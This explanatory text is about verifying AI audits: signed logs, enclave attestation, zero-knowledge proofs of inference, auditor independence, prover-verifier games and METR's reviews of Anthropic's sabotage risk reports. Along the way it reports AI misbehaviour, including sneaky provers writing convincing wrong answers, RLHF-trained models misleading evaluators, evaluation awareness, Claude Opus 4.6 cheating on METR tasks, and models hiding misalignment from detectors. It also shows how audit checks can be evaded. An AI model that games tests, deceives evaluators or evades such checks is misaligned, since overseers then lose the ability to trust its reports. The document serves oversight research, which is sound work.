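### Faults that nobody planted

Most evidence about natural faults comes from discovering what auditors missed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. The assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviours, so METR suspected that others remained undiscovered. It also warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. Anthropic's pre-release tests had also missed the recklessness behind the cybersecurity incidents described earlier.

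AuditBench accidentally included a natural fault. Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted, and found that some models continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply, in 20.3% of the transcripts. They traced this to an error in the training data, where 11.2% of the examples for one training method had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false positives. This shows that auditing transcripts can reveal a natural fault, at least when it is this frequent and conspicuous.

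None of these cases gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many natural faults there were in total. Marks suggests testing auditors on released models whose problems have since become public, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for being sycophantic. But an AI auditor might have read about those problems during training, so the organisers would have to choose problems that became public after it was trained.

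Two auditors working separately can also produce a rough estimate of the total number of faults, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the first finds 12 real faults in the refund agent, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults, which suggests that it detects about 50% of all faults and that its 10 come from a total of about 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain undiscovered. This estimate will be too low if the auditors tend to miss the same faults, as two agents built on the same model might.

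## Making the evidence checkable by someone else

A measured detection rate helps the shop's managers only if they believe the auditor's account of the work. Suppose the auditor reports that the refund agent got 480 of 500 decisions right and has no serious faults. A manager who distrusts the auditor, or the developer who paid for the audit, has four questions:

1. Is the agent that the auditor tested the one now handling refunds?
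2. Did the auditor run the test that the report describes?
3. Has anyone altered the record since?
4. What does the record leave out?

Several kinds of evidence bear on the first three questions. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What the reader must still take on trust |
|---|---|
| Written report | Everything the auditor writes |
| Transcripts and code | That the transcripts are genuine |
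| Independent re-run | That the system in the re-run is the one in use |
| Signed log | That the records were true when someone signed them |
| Attestation by protected hardware | The maker of the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, and that the proof covers the model customers actually get |

### Reports, transcripts and code

An audit report is easy to produce, and a reader can't judge it by how well documented it looks. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy, citing descriptions of another model's internal activity as evidence. When Yoo gave the auditing model descriptions that belonged to a different passage, without telling it, the reports still cited 9.7 pieces of evidence on average, compared with 10.1 when the descriptions matched the passage.

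Reviewers judged that 39 of the 60 mismatched reports were largely correct but seriously misused evidence. The auditing model had access to the policy passage, so it often reached sound conclusions and then attached irrelevant citations. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A stronger model might have detected the mismatch, but readers still need to check the cited evidence rather than count citations.

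If the auditor releases the 500 requests, the agent's decisions and the scoring code, a reader can score the decisions again and look for false passes. The auditor has to remove customers' names first. Releasing the requests also makes them unsuitable for testing later versions, because the developer can train the next version on them. And a transcript is a text file that anyone can edit, and nothing in it proves which model wrote the replies.

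### Running the audit again

An outsider can check the transcripts by sending the same 500 requests to the agent, but the replies won't all be identical, even if everyone is honest. Many systems choose their words partly at random. Rounding also causes variation, because it can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4 in turn. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

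Language models add up millions of numbers. Solberg explains in *Sable* (2026) that the results depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the software and with how many requests the computer processes together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and that choice affects every later word.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran one small model three times on a multiple-choice benchmark, with 500 questions each time. Its accuracy was 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. They attribute the differences to randomness in the model's word choice. A claim that the model scores at least 50% would have passed on the first two runs and failed on the third.

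The auditor should therefore run the test twice and publish how often the two runs disagree. Suppose the refund agent's two runs differ on 15 of the 500 decisions. If an outsider's run then differs from the auditor's on 17, there is no cause for concern, but a difference of 60 probably means the outsider tested a different model, prompt or setting.

This comparison works less well when a provider substitutes a cheaper model only some of the time. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without changing the model name. It could route requests to a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights less precisely, drop earlier parts of a conversation, cut the reasoning budget, or return a stored answer to a similar question. Song writes that if the provider does any of these rarely enough, customers can't detect it from the text alone.

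Suppose the refund agent's audited model is right 96% of the time, a cheaper one is right 85% of the time, and the provider sends 10% of requests to the cheaper one. Accuracy falls to 94.9%, which a fresh sample of 500 can't reliably distinguish from 96%. Comparing individual decisions is more sensitive. If the cheaper model disagrees with the audited one on 18% of requests, the outsider should expect about 22 disagreements in the sample, compared with 15 if the provider used only the audited model. That difference is suspicious but not conclusive.

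Someone who holds the weights can do a better check by repeating the calculation with the same random choices, or by testing whether the model's internal numbers match within a tolerance. Song points out that this requires the weights, the complete input and the random seed, and that a customer of a closed model has none of these. A regulator might be able to demand them.

### Signed logs

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and altering a single character of the file changes it. To protect a log, the software that runs the agent can sign each record, combine the hashes of all 500 records into one, and deposit that combined hash with an outside witness. If anyone later alters a record, the combined hash recomputed from the log will no longer match the deposited one. This takes little computing, and the deposited hash reveals nothing useful about the requests.

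The deposited hash also lets the auditor reveal only part of the log, without letting them choose which part. Suppose the auditor has wrongly marked 50 of the 500 decisions as correct. An outsider picks 30 records at random, checks that they match the hash and marks them again. There is about a 4% chance that none of the 50 errors is in this sample.

Signing a log makes it hard to change later, but it doesn't ensure that the log was true when it was signed. If the developer's own software writes the log, the developer can invent 500 good decisions and sign them.

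### An attested audit, step by step

Attestation addresses this weakness by having the hardware vouch for the program that produced the record. Some processors can run a program in an *enclave*, a sealed area whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner cannot read or change it. The chip holds a secret key that its maker installed, and uses it to sign a statement of which software is in the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues use this to let a developer and an auditor who distrust each other run a test together:

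1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs the software's hash together with that key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. Neither can read the other's files.
3. The enclave runs the test code on the model and produces a single overall result.
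4. The chip signs a record that links the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to the result. The enclave publishes this record in a public log.
5. Later, a customer connects to an enclave that loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the log. With each reply, the customer gets a signed statement linking the model, the request, the reply and the audit result.

The fifth step answers the manager's first question, which an ordinary audit does not. For the refund agent, the hashes would have to cover the instructions and tools as well as the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that does part of this, with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt.

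The prototype was slow because its enclaves could not use graphics chips (GPUs). It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) at 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens therefore took about 15 hours instead of eight minutes, and cost $5.80 instead of $0.12.

Newer hardware has removed most of the speed penalty of running a model in protected mode. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a 229-billion-parameter model in this mode and lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With standard, unadapted software, the loss was 30% to 40%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on one GPU of the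 previous generation. An auditor can now attest a test of a large model with little loss of speed, provided someone configures the machine carefully.

These are measurements of speed, and Asad and Grunseid state that they did not test whether the protection holds. Researchers have broken enclaves before, and Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that exploit side effects of the computation, malicious interrupts and memory addressing. Readers also have to trust the chip's maker. Running the audit on chips from several makers reduces the risk of a false result, since readers can choose which chip to trust. But it makes leaks more likely, because a single broken enclave exposes the model and the questions.

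### A zero-knowledge audit, step by step

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a result came from a stated computation without revealing the secret inputs. No trusted chip is necessary. The method relies on a *commitment*, a published value that fixes the secret data without disclosing them. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built an early system of this kind called ZkAudit, which covers training as well as testing:

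1. The developer publishes a commitment to each training example, and can't change the examples afterwards.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which the model sees them.
3. The developer trains the model and produces a proof that each update to the weights followed the stated procedure.
4. The developer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. Someone proposes an audit function, such as "count the training images that match this list of copyrighted works". The developer runs it on the committed data and weights, and publishes the answer with a proof.
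6. Anyone can check the proofs, at about a hundredth of a second each.

ZkAudit worked only for small models. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on numerical precision. A complete audit cost as little as $108 for an image classifier and $10 for a simple recommender system.

Proof systems from late 2026 can handle language models, though most prove only that a model produced an output, not how the developer trained it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces one such system, FlashProve, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each reply came from it. Solberg's Sable does something similar for smaller models. The next table uses their published speeds to estimate how long each system would take on 500 refund requests of the lengths shown, running on one GPU. The GPUs differ between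 systems, so the times aren't directly comparable.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Parameters | 32 billion | 400.7 billion |
| Length of each request | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Time to prove all 500 | 13 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Total size of the proofs | 71 GB | 9.4 GB |
| What each proof covers by default | The whole reply | One token |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

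For Sable, the proofs would cost about $32 at public GPU prices, and checking them would take 2.6 hours on one processor core. FlashProve's default would be enough for an agent that answers with the single token "refuse", but not for one that first writes out its reasons. FlashProve also has an option that checks every token of a reply, but less strictly.

These overheads are acceptable for an audit but high for everyday service. Solberg estimates that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves. Pogorelec (2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, spot checks for heavy traffic, and protected hardware where the parties are willing to trust it.

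The proofs apply to a modified version of the model. Both systems replace the usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the ordinary version differ in their most likely next token at 13.7% of positions in a test text. A provider that serves customers the ordinary version may therefore be unable to prove an honest reply. To use Sable properly, the provider has to serve the whole-number version, and the auditor has to test that version.

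Song's FlashProve-Next, an independent project despite its name, tries to avoid this by proving randomly chosen parts of the ordinary computation within a margin for rounding. If a provider falsifies a share $\sigma$ of the work and the proof checks $k$ random parts, the chance of escaping detection is

$$(1-\sigma)^k$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $k = 105$, this probability is $2^{-105}$, so even a provider that retried $2^{64}$ times would have less than one chance in a trillion of succeeding. But at this default, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 691 checks for every 105 at the default, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

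*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all of the model's internal values and then discloses a few of them. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the faster method reveals more about the model, because each proof has to include some of its weights.

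Proofs of training have progressed less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles language models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, proving the operations it covers took 131 seconds on a sample of 512 tokens, a tiny part of any real training run.

### Who controls the auditor, and what the auditor shares with the system

Even perfect proof that the auditor ran the test doesn't show that the auditor wanted to find faults or could see them. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales.

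| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and system share | Who could alter the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | The system's operator or provider |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before it commits to the record |
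| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No AI component and no source of data | Only someone who defeats the protected hardware |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because a dishonest party needs only one weak point. Suppose an outside firm audits the refund agent from signed, witnessed logs, which earns a 2 on the first and third scales. If the firm's auditing agent runs on the same model as the refund agent, with the same tools and hosting, the audit gets a 0 on the second scale and therefore a 0 overall. If a company won't disclose which components it uses, the second grade can't exceed 1.

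The second scale matters because systems with common parts tend to miss the same things. If a customer's message contains hidden text that tricks the refund agent, it may trick an auditing agent on the same model too. Adding more such auditors helps less and less. If the misses of any two auditors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ auditors are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

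independent ones. This is the same correction that applied to repeated requests from one customer. At $\rho = 0.5$, ten auditors are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth 1.98, so no number of them is worth more than two.

Using models from different companies helps, but perhaps not much. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine judge models from seven families were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Even reviewers with nothing in common can make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Later theory attributes such shared failures to inputs that are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore reserve grade 3 for audits that also use fixed, rule-based checks. For refunds, a short program could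 check each delivery date against the 30-day limit.

They also calculate how much a conventional internal audit of a purchasing agent would add. In this audit, a company team runs a second agent on the same model and relies on the provider's logs. They assume that 90% of the faults the first agent misses are ones that the second must miss for the same reason. The second catches nearly all of the other 10%, or 9.9% of the total. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what its agent catches:

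$$0.099 \times 0.6 \approx 5.9\%$$

The audit finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. It misses every fault that leaves no trace in the logs, such as an operator rewriting them.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the 5.9% from parameters they chose, not from data on a real audit. They report that other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. Their model also leaves out whatever the human team finds through its own testing, so it describes the second agent's contribution, not that of internal auditors in general.

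The lowest-grade rule also has a drawback, because it can give the same grade to audits that surface very different shares of faults. In the same model, an internal team with a different AI model and attested records surfaces at least 51.6% of every kind of fault considered, but its audit gets only a 1 because the team reports to the company. An audit by a regulator's auditor who relies on the provider's logs also gets a 1, although it surfaces no faults of some kinds. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want reports to give all three grades, not just the lowest.

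### Unaltered records that cover only part of what happened

A genuine record can still mislead if it omits some results. Suppose the auditor sent the refund agent 540 requests, 40 timed out, and the signed log contains only the 500 that produced a decision. If 480 of those decisions were right, the log supports a score of 96%, but counting the timeouts as failures lowers the score to 88.9%. An auditor could also run the whole test five times and publish only the best run, with a valid attestation. Publishing a notice before each run would expose this, because readers would see four notices without results.

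Ghanem and Al-Bander take real examples from a company that monitors public web addresses and keeps hashes of their contents. Its software stopped reading each page after 8,388,608 bytes. At 74 addresses, it returned exactly that number of bytes, so it had probably read only the beginning of each page. The hash of such a reading would be correct, and a chip could attest it, but the hash would not cover the rest of the page.

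They propose that every record an audit relies on should carry a *declaration of scope* with three parts:

- whether the observation finished
- the population that the record comes from
- what the auditor excluded, with a reason for each kind of exclusion

For the refund audit, a declaration might read: "We drew 540 requests at random from the 61,000 that the shop received in February. All runs have ended. We excluded 40 requests because the agent timed out before making a decision." A manager can then object to the exclusion or ask about December. Without a declaration, a record supports conclusions only about what it contains. The declaration is separate from the evidence grade because a stronger signature can't make up for missing records.

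Evidence can also have the wrong scope within the system. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety rules that shipped with most of its rules unloaded and no warning. An attestation of the package's name and version would still have been correct, so they ask for a record of the rules in force while the system ran.

FlashProve has similar gaps. According to Solberg, it doesn't check the random choice of words, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter reply. If the refund agent wrote "We can refund you if you return the item", a customer who received only "We can refund you" would have a valid proof of a reply that left out the condition.

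### Keeping secrets while showing the evidence

In an audit, the developer wants to keep the weights secret, the auditor wants to keep the questions secret so that nobody can train on them, and customers expect privacy. An enclave can hide each party's secrets from the others. ZkAudit hides the weights and training data but not the model's architecture, and the developer has to see the audit function to run it. Because the developer has already committed to the current model, it can't adjust that model to suit the test, but it can prepare the next one for it. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on whether the auditor would rather trust a chip maker or show the test to the developer.

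Proofs can leak information about the model. Each Sable proof reveals a little, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. That is 38 audits of 500 requests each, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. Song warns that a provider sometimes can't produce a proof, and that each failure reveals something about the model's hidden calculations.

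Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the auditor chose the right test. If the refund auditor's answer key accepts every polite reply, the chip will still sign the resulting 96%, and a zero-knowledge proof of that score will still be valid. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their proofs do not protect against tampering with the training data before the developer commits to that data.

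In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the enclave can compress a model, attest that the compressed version came from the original, and test only the compressed version. The attestation proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the original. On the multiple-choice benchmark, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave, while the original scored 58.9% on a GPU. Other differences in the set-up explain part of that gap.

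The proofs are still useful despite this objection, because they establish which test the auditor ran. Once the hashes of the code and questions are public, the auditor can't quietly replace a bad answer key after someone criticises it. The auditor could show the test in confidence to a second reviewer, who would confirm that it matches the hashes and publish an opinion on whether it suits the claim. The auditor could then publish the questions after retiring them.

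## Drawing a conclusion that should convince a sceptic

Even if every record is genuine, readers still have to judge whether the records support the claim, and they can get this wrong in both directions. The shop's managers may accept a false claim that the refund agent meets the 95% threshold because the report is well written, or doubt a true one because it is badly explained. The auditor should aim for a report that convinces a careful reader if the claim is true and couldn't have done so if it were false.

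### Completeness and soundness

Computer scientists study a simpler version of this problem in *proof systems*, where a *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* that a statement is true. A good proof system meets two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, the prover can get the verifier to accept it.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it, whatever argument the prover uses.

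A manager who rejects every report is sound but not complete, and one who accepts every report is complete but not sound. The shop could measure both soundness and completeness by preparing 20 reports, ten on agents known to meet the claim and ten on agents known to fall short, and making each as persuasive as possible. Suppose the managers accept nine of the ten true claims and four of the ten false ones. If true and false claims are equally common, an accepted claim has a 9 in 13 chance of being true, or 69%. If the managers had accepted only one false claim, the chance would be 90%.

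Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to train language models to meet both conditions on grade-school maths problems. Their prover $h$ writes a solution to a problem $x$, and a smaller model, the verifier $v$, scores it from 0 to 1. In the ideal case, for every problem $x$ and every solution $z$ that a prover of the same type could write:

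$$\text{Completeness:}\quad h(x) \text{ is correct and } v(x, h(x)) = 1$$

$$\text{Soundness:}\quad z \text{ is incorrect} \implies v(x, z) = 0$$

Real models can only approximate this. Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs in rounds:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover received an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. As a helpful prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. As a sneaky one, it earned them for convincing solutions that were wrong.
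3. The next round began with a new verifier, which also trained on the latest sneaky solutions.

The researchers then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. For comparison, they had trained one prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. Over the rounds of the game, the contractors got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though this second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

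Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers only to raise the verifier's score. Against verifiers with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, this could push the share of correct solutions below 20% until round 4. Verifiers ten times larger resisted the attack after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 training steps tested.

People are vulnerable to the same pressure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training models on human approval made them more convincing but no better at the task. After this training, evaluators with a few minutes per answer accepted wrong answers more often, by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems. A developer who redrafts an audit report each time a manager rejects it puts the manager under similar pressure, even if the developer doesn't mean to mislead anyone.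 The company can protect itself by showing the final draft to someone who hasn't seen the earlier ones.

Making solutions easy to check reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. Their checkable prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by dividing the work between two models. A *solver* finds the answer by any method, and a *translator* rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check, keeping the same answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9%, while a single prover trained in roughly the older way got 22.3%.

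Kim and Lee used small models from 2023 and 2024 and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also suggest that the single prover may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. Still, an auditor can divide the work the same way, first using whatever method works to find a fault and then building a demonstration that the managers can check.

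### Evidence from behaviour and evidence from inside the model

It is disputed how far an auditor needs such a demonstration when the evidence comes from a model's internal activity. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people will take strong, expensive action, such as withdrawing a model, only if the evidence rests at least partly on behaviour they can understand. Suppose a tool that reads a model's internal activity indicates that one of the model's actions would have terrible consequences and is unlikely to be an accident. However well tested the tool was, Redwood Research doubts that the people in charge would respond if nobody could see, even after an explanation, how the action would cause those consequences.

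This is a prediction about what will persuade people, but how far the tool should persuade them depends on its error rates. If it raises an alarm on 18 of 20 models with planted faults and on one of 20 sound models, an alarm deserves serious attention even when the model's behaviour looks normal. The auditors who discounted a correct probe in the sandbagging game had no error rates for it, so their caution was reasonable.

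The case for internal evidence is strongest when a model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, because an auditor who relies only on behaviour could then run any number of tests and find nothing. Redwood Research accepts that internal evidence is useful in several ways. It can lead an auditor to an input on which the model visibly misbehaves, and it can help to show whether a model that sabotaged research did so deliberately. Developers who trust the evidence can take their own precautions, and a company could commit in advance to act on it. For example, the shop and the developer could agree that an alarm above a certain level suspends the refund agent until someone has investigated, so that nobody has to be persuaded at the time.

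Redwood Research also warns that almost any model can be made to look misaligned if someone searches hard enough for a bad output. An auditor who tried 100,000 messages before finding one that got a late refund approved should report that number next to the message. One commenter on the post wants interpretability researchers to explain their results better, so that the people who matter understand why an alarm is worrying. Another objects to Redwood Research's suggestion that developers could train models against a robust detector, because a model might learn to hide its misalignment from the detector.

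### Building the argument

One demonstration can prove that the refund agent has a fault. A claim that the agent works needs many pieces of evidence, and the auditor should write down how they fit together so that a sceptic can attack each part:

1. State the top claim, with its scope and threshold.
2. List the sub-claims that would together make it true. If the top claim could still be false when all of them hold, one is missing.
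3. Give the evidence for each sub-claim.
4. Write down the strongest reason that each one could be wrong, preferably with help from someone who would like to see the claim fail.
5. Record what was done about it. The auditor may have run a further test, narrowed the claim or left the doubt open as a stated limitation.

Suppose the developer claims that in every month of next year, at least 95% of the refund agent's decisions on requests in English will be correct.

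| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest reason it could be wrong | What the auditor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer key is right | Reviewers fixed the acceptable sets in advance | The same manager trained all the reviewers | Had staff from another branch mark 100 of the cases |
| The scorer follows the key | Its error rates on known decisions | The agent's real mistakes may be harder to spot | Read a random sample of passes |
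| The sample resembles next year's requests | 1,500 requests from February | Christmas brings more gifts, which the agent handles badly | Tested 300 requests from last December |
| The shop will use the agent that was tested | Matching hashes of the model, instructions and tools | The provider may update the model | Made the conclusion lapse after any update |

The agent gets 270 of the December requests right, or 90%, with a 95% interval whose upper limit is about 93.4%. The auditor can't support the claim for December, and has to either reject it or narrow it to months that resemble February. If the auditor narrows it, the report should still include the December result, because a reader who saw only the narrower claim might assume that nobody had tested December.

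Small doubts about the sub-claims add up. If the doubts are unrelated, an auditor who is 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims can be only about 81% sure that all of them hold. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the auditor would need to be almost 99% sure of each one.

Separate lines of evidence for the same claim can together support a stronger conclusion than any one of them could alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on this. One of the eight main claims in its section on misalignment is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely". The four sub-claims under it cover Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. Each sub-claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

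Four modest conclusions can justify a strong one if the lines of evidence are likely to fail for different reasons. However, if models recognise tests, Anthropic could have overestimated the alignment of both its earlier and current models, and two of the four lines would fail together. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that such evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. A sceptic should therefore ask which single mistake would damage the most parts of any such argument.

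### How much evidence is enough

International Standard on Auditing 500 requires financial auditors to obtain "sufficient appropriate" evidence. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and auditors need more where the risk of error is higher. Appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Under the standard, more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Another 10,000 February requests would give the refund audit more evidence, but that evidence would be no more relevant to December, and no more reliable if the developer had written the logs.

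Auditors in other industries also tell readers how confident they are, by offering "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access | Length and rough cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
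|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company tells them | Can query several versions of one system, and sees a little non-public information about it | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, internal documents and staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
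| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | All models and training data, and the authority to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | That nobody has invented an evasion technique unknown to the designers | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

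An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one in use, which can expose careless work or selective reporting. AAL-3 should uncover most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy a reader who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity, such as a rival country checking compliance with a treaty.

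Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all companies at the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the dates they gave for both depend on large investments starting soon. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay, so it needs new funding arrangements as well as new technology.

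The scheme has weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards, so the label could lead readers to trust the work more than they should. Each level also combines access, duration, methods and independence, and an audit may meet different levels on different counts. For example, an auditor who sees confidential documents for three weeks has AAL-2 access for an AAL-1 length of time. Finally, a level describes the auditor's access and effort, so readers also need to see the argument, because even a high-level audit can reach its conclusion by bad reasoning.

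No shop would spend $300,000 to audit a refund agent, but any auditor can copy the table's second column and list what they took on trust.

### When a conclusion expires

An accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. They suggest automated monitoring for things that change quickly and periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions. They also suggest an extra review after a new release or a serious incident.

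For the refund agent, the report could state that its conclusion lapses when any of these things happens:

- The developer or the model's provider changes the model, the instructions or the tools.
- The shop changes its refund policy.
- The share of requests that the agent approves in a month moves outside a range set during the audit.
- Twelve months pass.

The approval rate is useful because the shop can check it automatically without knowing which decisions are right. A jump from 62% to 75% might only mean that a supplier sent out a faulty batch of headphones, but the auditor would need to confirm that. A lapsed conclusion may still be true, but the shop can't rely on the old evidence for it until someone has checked what changed.

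### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's outside reviews of Anthropic's reports show how such an argument holds up against a sceptical reader. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by misaligned actions of Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It considered eight ways in which sabotage could lead to one, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and made four supporting claims:

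1. Its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals.
2. Its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.
4. Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning, together with Anthropic's safeguards, would make ambitious sabotage very difficult.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages withheld from the public, along with a draft of an internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication.

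METR agreed with the overall conclusion but said it was "uncertain" about the third claim, partly because of the doubts about evaluation awareness mentioned earlier. It had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for Claude Opus 4.5, although it hadn't tested the two models in quite the same way. METR also wanted Anthropic to state that its conclusion assumed no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards.

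METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. The company relied mostly on a survey in which, by its account, none of 16 employees believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Originally, three of them had thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been considering a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR pointed out that following up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk could have pressured them.

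Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's comments, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic had traced misalignment mainly to reinforcement learning, when other stages of training might also cause it. Anthropic's private answers resolved or softened some other points. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. It had also done a basic human review of those tasks, which reassured METR. The public can't check these exchanges and has to rely on METR's judgement.

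Further questioning about the survey uncovered an error. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) reports that one of the five employees had never directly answered that the model fell short. The accurate result was therefore 15 of 16, with one answer missing. METR's March review had repeated the claim that all five had changed their answers. The survey's lowest option was "<50% chance", so even a unanimous result could have meant that every employee put the chance at 40%.

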